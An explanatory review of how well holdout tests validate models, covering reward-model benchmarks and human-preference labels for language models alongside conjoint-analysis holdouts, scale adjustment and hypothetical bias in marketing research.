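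**New annotators.** The InstructGPT paper divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new annotators and 72.4% for those in the training data. The small drop is encouraging, but all the annotators worked on the same project, with the same detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. Pairs of regular annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which would put the upper bound on accuracy at about 84% if the comparisons were similar.

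*PEBS* (2026) reports a test with more varied people, using PRISM, a collection of preference judgements by participants from 75 countries. The training set had 1,113 people and the test set another 278. A reward model with 7 billion parameters predicted 64.0% of the new people's choices, only about three points more than a model with half a billion. PRISM participants judge responses in their own conversations, so the test prompts were new too. The lower accuracy could come from the new people or the new prompts, or these choices may be less consistent, which would limit how accurately any model could predict them.

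A reward model can learn to recognise which language model wrote a response. If one model's responses win 70% of their comparisons in a data set, a rule that always picks that model's style is right in 70% of those comparisons, but it can't choose between two responses from other models. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,331 pairs of legal answers, has an imbalance that a reward model could exploit in this way. Strong commercial models wrote a larger share of its chosen responses, and medium-sized models appear more often among the rejected ones. Researchers can check whether a reward model relies on who wrote the response by holding out every response from some of the models, or by comparing only responses of similar origin.

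The problem is worse when a language model also supplies the labels. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that most of the AI judges it tested strongly favoured "student" models trained on data from an AI related to the judge. A reward model trained on such labels could learn this bias and so score well on a test that uses the same judge.

**New domains.** *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models across four data sets, three about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. When a model trained on helpfulness is tested on harmlessness, the prompts are new, but the annotators also applied a different standard. A drop in accuracy could come from either change or both.

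Training a reward model on comparisons from a particular domain can greatly improve its accuracy there. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested reward models on 200 human-labelled comparisons of how AI agents handled private information. The base models got 43 to 52% right before training, and the best trained model got 83%, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The training and test comparisons came from the same collection, so the 83% shows how well the model learned these annotators' judgements about privacy. It might be less accurate for another group's.

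### Who supplies the right answer?

A holdout test measures how well a reward model predicts human choices only if the held-out labels are human choices, even when the training and test data don't overlap. The labels in reward-model benchmarks come mainly from people who compared the responses, checks of whether a response is correct, and other AI models. Many scores that developers publish as agreement with human preferences use labels from the last two sources.

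RewardBench consists of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, covering chat, safety and reasoning. Its developers took the prompts and responses from existing evaluations, which is partly why so many of these items turned up in training data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *RewardBench 2*. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and the researchers checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

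The people who wrote these prompts did not choose the winning responses. Malik and colleagues deliberately tested correctness, because they wanted to avoid prescribing subjective preferences. They established the right answer differently in each of six domains:

- For factual questions, two language models judged each response, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed.
- For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked whether the response complied.
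- For mathematics, they took the most common answer among many attempts and then checked every item by hand.
- For safety, a language model applied written rules about when to refuse, and people checked the results.
- For a domain called Focus, they had a model answer slightly altered prompts, so that the wrong responses were off the point.
- For questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the reward model had to score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

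This is a sensible way to test whether a reward model recognises errors, but it provides little evidence about choices between two correct answers. The correctness labels also depend partly on AI judgement, which is used for the factual questions that make up a quarter of the benchmark.

AI labels are even more common in training data. In Liu and colleagues' set of 81,973 pairs, another reward model chose the winner in 73% and GPT-4 in 10%. The remaining 17% are listed as human-labelled, but about half of those follow a rule that refusing is better when the request is harmful and complying is better when it is harmless. That leaves about 9% of all pairs in which people rated the two responses for helpfulness.

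Some benchmarks, such as *LegalRewardBench*, combine automatic scoring with human verification. In a blind check of 5% of its pairs, people agreed with each other, and with the automatic labels, about 80% of the time. A reward model with a perfect score would therefore match a person's independent judgment on only about 80% of pairs. The check covered fewer than 70 pairs, so the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

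### A test of varied preferences without human choices

Correctness tests assume one best response for everybody. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark in which the best response depends on what the user wants. They had language models write four answers to the same question, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then had a model write a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each set of four answers has 12 prompts. The benchmark has 1,097 sets.

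The best of the 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the intended answer in 70.0% of pairs but ranked it above all three alternatives in only 49.2% of sets. The second figure is lower mostly because the task is harder. If the model's errors in the three comparisons were independent, it would succeed on just 34% of sets (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70).

No user chose any of the answers in RMGAP. Language models wrote the prompts and answers and matched them, and people inspected a random 20% of the items. RMGAP therefore tests whether a reward model follows a preference stated in the prompt, as interpreted by another language model. It can't show whether the reward model would infer what someone wants from an ordinary, less explicit question. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), people rated all 2,830 pairs, but they applied personalised scoring guides instead of choosing the answers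 they preferred themselves.

RMGAP's consistency test needs fewer assumptions. Zhou and Li checked whether a reward model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three versions of a prompt. If the paraphrases mean the same thing, a changed ranking is a fault regardless of who supplied the right answers. The Skywork model kept the same order 58% of the time. A large general-purpose language model asked to rank the answers was almost as accurate on pairs, at 69.8%, but was consistent only 16% of the time. The measure is strict, though, because swapping the two worst answers counts as a failure.

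### The same model on human votes

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, tested the same Skywork model on human votes from LM Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous language models. They also tested LM Arena's own reward model, and left out pairs that users had called a tie:

| Type of prompt | Pairs | LM Arena's model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
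| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

The Skywork model scores 78.4 on RewardBench 2, which asks it to pick the best of four responses, while guessing would score about 25. On the 376 pairs from everyday questions here, it is right 59.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. There are fewer coding pairs, and its accuracy on them is barely distinguishable from chance.

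Noisy votes can't fully explain the low scores. Both reward models were tested on the same pairs, and LM Arena's model got 74.2% of the everyday ones right, so attainable accuracy is probably at least about that high. The Skywork model scored about 15 percentage points lower on those pairs.

But LM Arena's model had two advantages. It is built on a language model four times as large, and its developers trained it on more than five million human preference pairs. Many of those pairs probably came from the same website as the test pairs. If so, the test used new pairs but the same pool of voters, layout and voting habits. The comparison can't show whether the model is better at predicting what people want or just how LM Arena's users vote. The score also excludes ties, so it doesn't cover all the comparisons users made, and users who called a tie presumably found those pairs harder to separate.

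Malik and colleagues found a much closer relationship between correctness and human votes when they compared whole benchmarks. Across 17 reward models they had trained, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced the latter benchmark, which its developers can refresh with new crowdsourced votes. The correlation shows only that reward models with better scores on one benchmark tended to do better on the other, and all 17 could rank in the same order on both and still predict human votes poorly.

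A reward-model score is direct evidence about human choices only if people made the held-out choices. The InstructGPT, PRISM, PrivacyAlign and LM Arena results meet that condition, each for its own group of people and kind of comparison. Their accuracies range from about 57% to 88%, but they can't be used to rank the reward models because the tests differ in the highest accuracy a model could reach and in how they treat ties. RewardBench 2 and RMGAP provide evidence about human choices only on the assumption that people would pick the responses those benchmarks count as correct. The Skywork model's results on LM Arena are a reason to test that assumption with new human votes before relying on it.

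## Where did marketing research find that holdout tests overstate validity?

Held-out questions usually have the same layout and about the same difficulty as the estimation questions, and respondents answer them in the same sitting, after settling into a routine. Marketing researchers have pointed to several ways these shared features can make a model look better than it is. Their evidence ranges from a plausible warning to an experiment with more than a thousand people.

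### Attribute order and layout

Huber and colleagues warned in their refrigerator study that validation choices that list the attributes in the same order as the survey can make the survey look more valid than it is. This happens only if the order affects how much weight people give each attribute in the survey and shifts those weights in the same direction in the validation choices.

Suppose a respondent would normally assign a large refrigerator 0.4 points more utility than a small, cheap one. The survey lists price first, which draws attention to it and adds 1.0 point to the cheap refrigerator's utility. The cheap one then leads by 0.6 points, so the respondent picks it 65% of the time. A model fitted to these answers predicts the cheap refrigerator and is right in 65% of held-out choices with the same layout. Without the order effect, the respondent picks the large one 60% of the time,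 and the model is right in only 40% of choices. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because 65% is also the highest accuracy any model could reach in the survey's layout. Moving price to the bottom of the list in the holdout tasks might reveal it.

An order effect can sometimes improve a forecast. If the shop also displays prices more prominently than capacity, the model trained on the price-first survey may predict the shop's sales better than a model of what people would choose under neutral conditions.

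Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and Wall (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, measured a presentation effect of this kind in choices about money. In the first of their four studies, they analysed the answers of 300 people who chose repeatedly between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, such as $24 tomorrow or $41 in 34 days. The sums and delays were the same for both groups, but one group saw the delays in days and the other in hours, so 34 days became 816 hours. According to the fitted model, at the start of the task people picked the larger, later sum about 56% of the time with days and 39% with hours.

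The experiment measured the format's effect on choices, not on a hit rate, but a holdout test could miss that effect. A model estimated from the hours version could predict held-out questions in hours very well and still underestimate how patient the same people would be with a savings account that pays out in two years.

### Questions that are too easy

The problem Orme described with respondents who insist on one brand affects common task designs. He notes that most conjoint surveys and holdout tasks of the preceding 25 years had minimal overlap, meaning that no attribute level appears twice in a choice set unless there are more products than levels. With three brands and three products, for example, each brand appears once.

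For example, suppose 60 of 100 tablet buyers each insist on a brand and the other 40 weigh all the features. In a holdout task with one tablet from each of three brands, the model correctly predicts the choices of all 60 brand loyalists and, say, half of the others, for a hit rate of 80%. Now suppose a shop sells three versions from each brand. The model still predicts the right brand for the 60, but its choice of version is no better than chance, so it gets about 20 of them right. Even if it is still right about half of the others, its hit rate falls to 40%. Hierarchical Bayes would do somewhat better than chance, because it draws on other respondents' answers.

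Orme thinks most respondents use a rule like this when a survey gets complicated, and he reports a strong movement towards questionnaires in which products share levels. He doesn't say how much minimal overlap raises hit rates.

An older experiment by Green and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much easy questions can make a model look more accurate than it is. They divided 120 business students into three groups of 40, and each group rated 32 descriptions of student apartments from 0 to 100. For the first group, rent was unrelated to quality, so the set included obvious bargains and obviously bad deals. Eleven of the 32 apartments were also dominated, meaning another was at least as good on all six attributes other than rent and better on at least one. For the second and third groups, rent rose with quality, and for the third the researchers had also replaced the dominated apartments.

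All three groups then ranked and rated the same 16 new apartments in four sets of four. These sets followed the third group's design, so the choices were hard.

| Apartments used for estimation | Fit to the estimation ratings (adjusted R²) | Correlation with the held-out ratings | First choices predicted (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent unrelated to quality | 0.713 | 0.558 | 49% |
| Rent rises with quality | 0.454 | 0.425 | 44% |
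| Rent rises with quality, none dominated | 0.439 | 0.428 | 43% |

Adjusted R² is the share of variation in the ratings that the partworths reproduce, corrected for the number of partworths. The first group's models looked far better by this measure, but they were only slightly ahead on the hard holdout sets, and the differences there were not statistically significant. Green and colleagues suggest that the first group's apartments were easier to rate because they differed more in utility. The R² figures come from the ratings used to estimate the partworths, but a holdout set of similarly easy apartments would probably also have made the first group's models look better than they were.

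The same result counts against a simple version of the argument about shared formats. The third group's models predicted the fewest first choices, but they should have predicted the most if models always did best on questions like those used to estimate them. The groups were small, however, and if each student's four answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 11 percentage points. The third group's models trailed the first group's by 5 or 6 points, so the matched design might still have had a true advantage of about 5 or 6 points, but probably not a much larger one.

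Huber and Hansen had reached a different conclusion in 1986. According to Green and colleagues, Huber and Hansen's conjoint questions predicted close choices better when they paired options of nearly equal utility. Green and colleagues called for more experiments to find out when this holds. They also noted that their own predictions were much less accurate than those in most conjoint studies, perhaps because the task was long.

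Their experiment also tested only one kind of mismatch, a difference in how quality levels and rents were combined. All the students read full written descriptions, used the same rating scale and did everything in one class session, so any effect of these shared features would have helped all three groups. The finding that mismatched apartments did no harm is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a mismatch in layout or a delay between the survey and the choice.

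### Smartwatches, three weeks later

Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019), in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, changed much more between the survey and the test. Their respondents were Americans interested in smartwatches who didn't own one. The watches had a silver or gold case, a round or rectangular face, one of three bands, and a price between $299 and $449. In each choice set, respondents picked one of three watches and then said whether they would buy it. The researchers used 16 sets for estimation and kept two as ordinary holdouts.

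The researchers randomly assigned people to four versions of the survey. Half the respondents saw text with simple drawings, and half saw realistic pictures that they could view in different ways. Within each half, some respondents knew that one person in 500 would win a prize worth $500, and that the winner's survey answers would determine whether it was a watch, cash or both. The others had the same chance of winning a cash prize that didn't depend on their answers.

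Hauser and colleagues waited three weeks so that respondents would forget their survey answers, then let them choose any of 12 watches, covering every combination of case, face and band, or buy nothing. They set the prices at random. In a follow-up test, people found this task more like a real purchase than the holdouts in the survey. Of the 1,693 people who completed the survey, 1,147 came back. The analysis excludes those who always chose to buy nothing, which leaves 1,044.

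Most of the published results compare the two extreme versions:

| Result | Text, answers don't affect prize | Realistic pictures, answers affect prize |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate in the survey's format (chance 25%) | 64% | 77% |
| Hit rate in the 12-watch market (chance 7.7%) | 24% | 39% |
| Share of uncertainty explained, survey format | 34% | 53% |
| Share of uncertainty explained, market | 16% | 33% |
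| Relative scale, survey | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Relative scale, market | 0.35 | 0.61 |

Much of the fall in the hit rate from 64% to 24% could come from the larger number of options. If a person's favourite is 2 points better than every alternative, the logit formula gives a 71% chance that they pick it over three alternatives and a 38% chance that they pick it over twelve, with the same preferences and the same random error.

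Two ways of correcting for chance give opposite results. The text survey's hit rates are 2.6 times chance in the survey format and 3.1 times chance in the market, which makes the market predictions look better. But the model's hit rate was 52% of the way from chance to perfect prediction in the survey format, and only 18% of the way in the market.

The scale estimates are more informative, since the logit formula already allows for the number of options. Hauser and colleagues estimated how much to multiply the survey partworths by when predicting the market choices, and called this multiplier validation-adjusted scale. They estimated it together with the partworths, but doing it in two steps gave almost the same answer. For the text survey, scale was 1.00 for the survey choices and 0.35 for the market choices. Relative to the differences in utility, random error was therefore nearly three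 times as large in the market as in the survey. For the realistic survey with incentives, scale fell much less, from 0.86 to 0.61.

Holdout tasks inside the survey could not have revealed this. Orme says utilities from a choice-based survey should already have the right scale for holdouts that look like the survey questions, at least for the same respondents. The predicted probabilities can therefore pass a calibration check within the survey but be far too extreme outside it. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the text survey's scale was "artificially inflated" because people find it easy to answer simple text questions consistently.

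Easy consistency is only one possible explanation. The market had four times as many watches, which may have made people choose less carefully, and some may have changed their minds in three weeks. The multiplier also falls if the partworths are wrong. If the survey's partworths were unrelated to people's market choices, the best multiplier would be zero, even if those choices were perfectly consistent. A multiplier of 0.35 may therefore mean noisier choices, poorer partworths, or both.

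These explanations don't easily explain the gap between the two surveys, because Hauser and colleagues assigned people to surveys at random and everyone later faced the 12-watch market after the same delay. Scale fell by 65% for the text survey and by 29% for the realistic one, so the survey's format probably caused much of the difference. Pictures seem to have mattered more than incentives, since market scale was 0.53 with realistic pictures alone and 0.41 with incentives alone.

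Surveys don't always overstate scale. In the Dutch travel study described earlier, the survey's scale was about a quarter of the scale in real choices, so uncorrected survey predictions would have put the choice probabilities too close to equal. Hauser and colleagues say it is still an open question when adjustment lowers scale. Their 12-watch market was also a research task, so it did not test how well surveys predict spending in real shops.

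### What rescaling does to a forecast

The adjustment can change a forecast a good deal without changing which product the model scores highest. Suppose each survey's model gives one watch a utility 2.0 points higher than another, and these are the only two options. Both models predict that the buyer will choose the better watch with probability 0.88. For the text survey, the adjustment multiplies the gap by 0.35, which leaves 0.70 points:

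P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.70)) = 0.67

For the realistic survey, the multiplier is 0.61 / 0.86, or 0.71. The gap shrinks to 1.42 points and the probability to 0.81.

| Utility gap in the survey | Prediction before adjustment | After adjustment, text survey | After adjustment, realistic survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 59% | 67% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 67% | 81% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 74% | 89% |

A firm that trusted the text survey would expect 5 buyers in 100 to choose a watch 3 points worse than its rival, but after adjustment it would expect 26.

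Scale also affects how buyers respond to price. When scale is high, choices depend little on random error, so a small price cut attracts many customers from a similar product, and competing firms drive prices down. When random error is larger, price cuts attract fewer customers and firms can charge more. The predicted smartwatch price varied by $158 over the range of scales that Hauser and colleagues considered. They found the same pattern in data from other studies. The predicted price of a digital camera, for example, fell from $275 to $195 as scale rose from 0.6 to 1.2.

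The best design can change as well. In their example, one company already sells a silver watch, and a second company has to choose between silver and gold. About two thirds of respondents preferred silver. At a scale of 0.8, the second company earns more by choosing gold, 81.2 against 72.7, because two silver watches would compete too fiercely on price. At a scale of 0.4 it earns more by copying the silver watch, 112.6 against 106.6. (These figures are price times market share, so they ignore costs.)

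The best choice switches from gold to silver when the scale falls below about 0.6. Adjusting the text survey's scale from 1.00 to 0.35 therefore changes the recommendation from gold to silver. For the realistic survey, the adjustment changes it from gold to a near tie. If the true scale is 0.4, choosing gold would cost the second company about $71 million, assuming Hauser and colleagues' market of 11.9 million watches.

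Few researchers make the adjustment. Hauser and colleagues reviewed 46 conjoint papers that appeared in *Marketing Science* between 2003 and 2018. Six dealt explicitly with scale or a related idea, and none discussed its implications for prices or product design. Commercial users of conjoint software nearly always keep the scale from the survey, often because they have no market data to compare it with. A delayed task like the 12-watch market can supply comparison data for products that don't exist yet.

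### Do respondents learn the questionnaire?

People change how they answer as a survey goes on. According to Orme, they rely more on brand in the first few tasks and more on price later, when they also choose "none" more often. Their answers also become less noisy, perhaps because they have worked out what they want or because they have found a quick way to get through the questions.

Li and colleagues argue that the quick way can hurt predictions. Each extra answer makes the partworth estimates more precise, but respondents also adapt to the task, and the estimates increasingly reflect habits that they won't use when shopping. In the researchers' mathematical model, the estimate after q questions is the sum of the person's real preference, a task habit that grows with q, and an estimation error that shrinks with q. Across people, its correlation with a real choice is

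σX² / √[(σX² + σN²)(σX² + α(q)σB² + γ(q)σE²)]

Here σX² is the variance of preferences between people and σN² is the random variation in the real choice. The habit adds α(q)σB², where α rises from 0 towards 1 as people answer more questions. Estimation error adds γ(q)σE², where γ falls from 1 towards 0. If the error shrinks quickly and the habit is strong enough, the correlation rises and then declines.

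The model covers only the real choice, but it's easy to add a held-out answer that contains the same habit. The figures below use a variance of 1 each for preferences, habits and random variation in choices, a starting variance of 4 for estimation error, and the functions α(q) = 1 − e^(−0.05q) and γ(q) = e^(−0.5q).

| Questions answered | Correlation with a real choice | Correlation with a held-out answer |
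|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

In this example, a researcher who checked only the held-out answers would conclude that 20 questions are better than 8, even though they are worse for predicting what people buy. With weaker habits, more questions would always help. The evidence from Li and colleagues' four studies is mixed on which case applies in practice.

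Their first study, on days and hours, used mouse tracking, with the sums and delays hidden in boxes that people could read only by moving the mouse over them. People opened an average of 8.9 boxes on the first of 32 questions and 4.9 on the last. They also spent more of their search comparing the two options on a single attribute. Their habits depended on the format. In the first half of the task, people increasingly compared delays when the delays were in hours, and sums when the delays were in days.

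The choices themselves changed much less. The researchers found no clear overall trend in how often people chose the larger, later sum, though people who began comparing the sums more often did tend to become more patient, with a correlation of 0.31. In the second half, people answered questions nearly identical to ones they had already seen, and their agreement with their first answers did not decline as the half went on. That suggests they weren't just getting bored and answering at random.

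The next two studies tested how many questions give the best predictions. Both used a questionnaire of 20 questions about money now or later, with each question chosen based on earlier answers. Li and colleagues tried to predict 1,308 people's answers to a separate questionnaire on the same subject. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future predicted best after nine questions, and estimates of their extra preference for immediate rewards did so after seven, with further questions making the predictions worse.

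The results for behaviour outside the questionnaires were weaker. The accuracy of the discounting estimate levelled off but did not fall, from the sixth question for an index of self-reported habits such as smoking, flossing and paying off credit cards, and from the seventh for the credit scores of 417 people in the third study. The adaptive questionnaire also deliberately makes later questions harder by offering options that the person should find almost equally attractive, which could lower the quality of the later answers without any change in habits.

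In the fourth study, on conjoint analysis, Li and colleagues reanalysed eye-tracking data from 70 people who had each made 20 choices among four Dell computers. The computers differed in processor speed, screen size, storage, technical support, antivirus subscription and price. The test was a single further choice among six computers, which some people made before the 20 questions and others afterwards. One randomly drawn participant received a computer they had chosen, plus whatever remained of €800. The test choice had a 50% chance of deciding the prize, and each of the other 20 had a 2.5% chance.

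People looked at 77% of the available information on the first question and 61% on the last, and concentrated on fewer attributes as they went on. The estimated partworths changed too, and the advantage of larger screens disappeared after the eighth question. The model's best average hit rate was 69%, after only six questions, when the test choice came last, and 56%, after three questions, when it came first.

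Li and colleagues use "hit rate" for the average probability that the model gave to the computer each person chose, not for the usual share of choices predicted correctly. Their measure depends on scale and can be higher for an overconfident model. In the earlier example where 70 of 100 people chose product A, the model that gave A a probability of 0.70 would score 58%, and the model that gave A 0.95 would score 68%, although the second model's log-likelihood was worse. A decline after six questions could mean that the model predicted the wrong computer more often, or that it made the same predictions with less confidence.

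Seventy people making one choice each is also a small test, particularly once they are split into two groups. They all saw the 20 questions in the same order, so the decline might have come from the particular computers in the later questions. Varying the order from person to person would separate the two explanations.

Li and colleagues also tested whether narrower search explained the decline in hit rates. People whose search was more concentrated had lower hit rates, but the relationship was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), and adding search to the analysis explained only 3% more of the variation in hit rates. The estimated indirect effects were significant at nearly all question numbers, but most of the evidence for the proposed mechanism is that search narrowed and hit rates fell over the same series of questions.

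The case that later questions add little to conjoint predictions is stronger than the case that they make them worse. A direct test of overstated validity would compare predictive accuracy on the six-computer choice with accuracy on held-out questions in the original format, after each number of questions. Adaptation might even help predict some purchases. Li and colleagues point out that shoppers also develop habits, such as always buying organic food if it costs less than 50% extra. For groceries or a regular fast-food order, a practised answer may be closer to the real choice than a careful first one.

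### Overconfident forecasts and wrongly ranked models

A firm might use a holdout test to decide how far to trust a sales forecast, or to choose between two surveys. The smartwatch results cast doubt on the first use but are fairly reassuring about the second. The text survey's predictions about the market were much too confident, but the version with realistic pictures and incentives had the higher hit rate both in the survey's own format (77% to 64%) and in the market (39% to 24%). The share of uncertainty explained gave the same ranking in both settings. Because the market was designed to be realistic, it probably resembled the version with pictures and incentives more than the text version, which may have increased the former's lead.

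Scale would have been a poor guide to which survey was better. Some researchers treat a higher scale as a sign of more accurate answers, and by that standard the text survey was better, at 1.00 against 0.86 for the realistic survey. But Hauser and colleagues measured scale relative to the weight people gave to price. With realistic pictures and incentives, the choice of band counted 2.46 times as much as a $150 price difference, compared with 1.88 times in the text survey. Multiplying these figures by scale makes the two surveys comparable, and gives the band a weight of 2.12 in the realistic survey and 1.88 in the text survey. The total weight of all four attributes was about the same in both, so the realistic version seems to have moved people's attention from price to the band without making their answers noisier overall.

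Overconfidence alone can't make a hit rate favour the wrong model, because rescaling leaves hit rates unchanged. A holdout test can favour the wrong model only if that model gained more than the other from something the survey and the holdout share. Li and colleagues' computer study may contain such a case, if a model based on all 20 questions would beat a six-question model on held-out questions but lose to it on the separate choice. The smartwatch study contains no such case, but it compared only two of its four surveys in this way.

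In the refrigerator example, a holdout test could rank two models wrongly. Suppose a second model ignores the layout and correctly predicts that the respondent would normally prefer the large refrigerator. On holdouts that list price first, the second model would be right 35% of the time and the first model 65%, so the first would rank higher. Without the order effect, the second would be right 60% of the time and the first 40%. Rescaling the first model wouldn't change either result.

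## How well do survey choices predict real purchases?

A respondent who picks a refrigerator in a holdout task doesn't have to pay for it. Even a delayed task like the smartwatch market is part of a research study. To learn whether partworths predict purchases, researchers have to compare the partworths' predictions with choices that have consequences.

### From the laboratory to the market

Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, sort choice data into five classes by how realistic the setting is. They illustrate them with drivers choosing a route, and count how many studies have used each class to check a hypothetical survey:

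| Setting | Example | Studies using it as the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical survey | An online questionnaire about routes | None |
| Laboratory choice with consequences | A driving simulator with real delays and real tolls | 39 |
| Instructed choice in the real world | Trips in the driver's own car at set times | 7 |
| Reported or tracked choice | Routes drawn on a map or recorded by GPS | 16 |
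| Choice observed without interference | Records from mobile phone networks | 7 |

Most of the 39 studies in the second row use a binding choice. The researcher draws one of the respondent's answers at random, and the respondent has to buy that product at the stated price.

Purchases in an ordinary market are rarely used as a benchmark, partly because many surveys are about products that nobody sells yet. Even after a launch, sales depend on factors that were held constant in the survey, such as advertising and availability. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30% of people would choose a new tablet if everyone knew about it and could find it. If advertising reaches 60% of buyers and 70% of shops have the tablet in stock, only about 42% of buyers can choose it, and its share will be about 13%. A firm that compared 13% with 30% would wrongly conclude that the partworths were inaccurate.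 A firm can also wrongly conclude that they were accurate, if heavy advertising raises sales of a product that people like less than the survey predicted.

Survey predictions can also become less accurate as markets change. Haghani and colleagues describe a study by Araña and León of how corporate social responsibility affects demand. The survey predicted market shares very accurately at first, but the real shares later followed patterns that the survey data couldn't reproduce.

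Early evidence that survey choices predict real ones is encouraging but limited. *Experimental Analysis of Choice* (Carson, Louviere and colleagues, 1994) reports that survey-based models tracked changes in public transport use in Xenia, Ohio, after a tornado. Another model was estimated from students who took a college entrance exam in 1987 and compared with the colleges some of them eventually chose. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the two sets of utilities were equal apart from scale, but the model had well over 100 terms, so the test could easily have missed differences in a few of them. In a third case, survey utilities for traffic-calming measures clearly failed to account for how the community received the measures once they were installed. Carson and colleagues concluded that the evidence was incomplete, and they gave little weight to the favourable anecdotes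 that several of them had contributed.

### Making survey answers count

Incentive alignment gives survey choices real consequences, usually by giving some respondents a product that depends on their answers. Ding, Grewal and Liechty set out the conditions for it in *Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis* (2005). Respondents must want more of the reward, the reward must depend on what they do, and other motives, such as pleasing the interviewer, must be weak in comparison. They compared an ordinary conjoint survey about food with an aligned one. According to Haghani and colleagues, the aligned version better predicted choices not used in the estimation.

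Drawing one choice at random and carrying it out works for restaurant meals, but a firm still designing a product can't supply every version in the survey. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) offers a method that needs only one real version, and tests it with an iPod package. Methods of this kind typically estimate from the respondent's answers the most they would pay for the real version, then draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than the estimate, the respondent buys at that price.

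Suppose the package is worth $150 to someone. If their answers imply $200 and the randomly drawn price is $180, they buy it and pay $30 too much. If their answers imply $100 and the price is $120, they miss the chance to buy it for $30 less than it is worth to them. The answers affect whether people buy but not the price, so people do best by answering truthfully. Ding found that this method predicted purchases substantially better than a standard conjoint survey.

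*Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis* (Wlömert and Eggers, 2016) compared survey predictions with actual adoption of a new music streaming service. Before the service launched, 2,679 music consumers completed one of four conjoint surveys. The first was a standard choice-based conjoint, and the second added incentive alignment. The third used a dual response, in which people first pick the best option and then say whether they would actually buy it. The fourth used both incentive alignment and a dual response. Five months after the launch, the researchers contacted the same people again to check who had adopted the service.

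Incentive alignment and the dual response each predicted adoption better than the standard survey did. Combining them did not improve prediction further, but it gave the most realistic estimates of how much people would pay. An estimate can become more realistic without changing the prediction. For example, if the service costs €10 a month and one person's estimated limit falls from €14 to a more realistic €12, that person is still predicted to subscribe.

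The dual response attaches no consequences to the answers, so part of the standard survey's problem was probably how it asked about not buying. The study is less informative about partworths, because adoption is a yes-or-no decision about one service, and a model can predict it well while misjudging how much people value sound quality relative to catalogue size. Everyone in the follow-up sample had at least heard of the service, which avoids some of the usual problems with market data, but the survey itself may have made some of them more likely to try it.

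Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, combined 134 estimates from 34 articles with 12,980 participants. On average, incentive alignment raised hit rates by 12%. That would lift a hit rate of 50% to 56% if the increase is proportional, or to 62% if it is in percentage points. The gain was larger for durable goods and services than for products people use up quickly, and it grew with the chance that a respondent's answers would be carried out. Indirect procedures like Ding's did not reduce the gain.

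Rescaling partworths doesn't change hit rates, so incentives must do more than correct overconfidence. They could make people answer more carefully, change how much weight they give to price, or make them more willing to say they would buy nothing. Part of the gain may also reflect only the similarity between survey and test, because when the test is a binding choice, it resembles the incentive-aligned survey more than the hypothetical one. Similarly, the smartwatch market probably resembled the realistic survey more than the text survey.

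Adaptive conjoint analysis, in which each question depends on the respondent's earlier answers, can sometimes replace incentives. Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues compared the two approaches in four experiments with 1,150 people, on products from pizza to fitness trackers. Their university, OVGU, reports in *Check out our new publication on (adaptive) choice-based conjoint analysis* (2024) that adaptive surveys predicted about as well as incentive-aligned ones, and that surveys with both features predicted best.

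Real stakes don't guarantee good answers, however. Haghani and colleagues cite an experiment by Luchini and Watson, who told participants how much money each option was worth, so the right choice was known. People often failed to choose the option that paid most, even when they were paid according to their choices.

### Hypothetical bias in four fields

Haghani and colleagues define hypothetical bias as the change in a chosen measure, such as a market share or the value people place on a feature, that results from collecting choices in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. The definition deliberately leaves the direction open. They reviewed 57 studies that compared the two kinds of setting:

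| Field | Studies | Usual benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Binding choices, often donations | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | Binding purchases, mostly of food and drink | Strong evidence of bias in 11 |
| Health | 10 | The same people's real decisions | No bias, or a negligible one, in 7 |
| Transport | 14 | Travel surveys, GPS, toll roads and laboratory tasks | No significant bias in only 2 |

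Across the four fields, nearly twice as many studies found bias as found little or none. That ratio is only a rough guide to how common bias is, because a small study can miss a large bias and the studies measured different things.

Haghani and colleagues suggest that health surveys predict choices well because patients and doctors take the questions more seriously than shoppers take questions about pasta. That is plausible, but the health studies also had a different design. All ten compared hypothetical and more realistic choices by the same people, who may try to appear consistent. In an environmental study by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, the bias was smaller when the same people made both kinds of choice than when a separate group made each kind.

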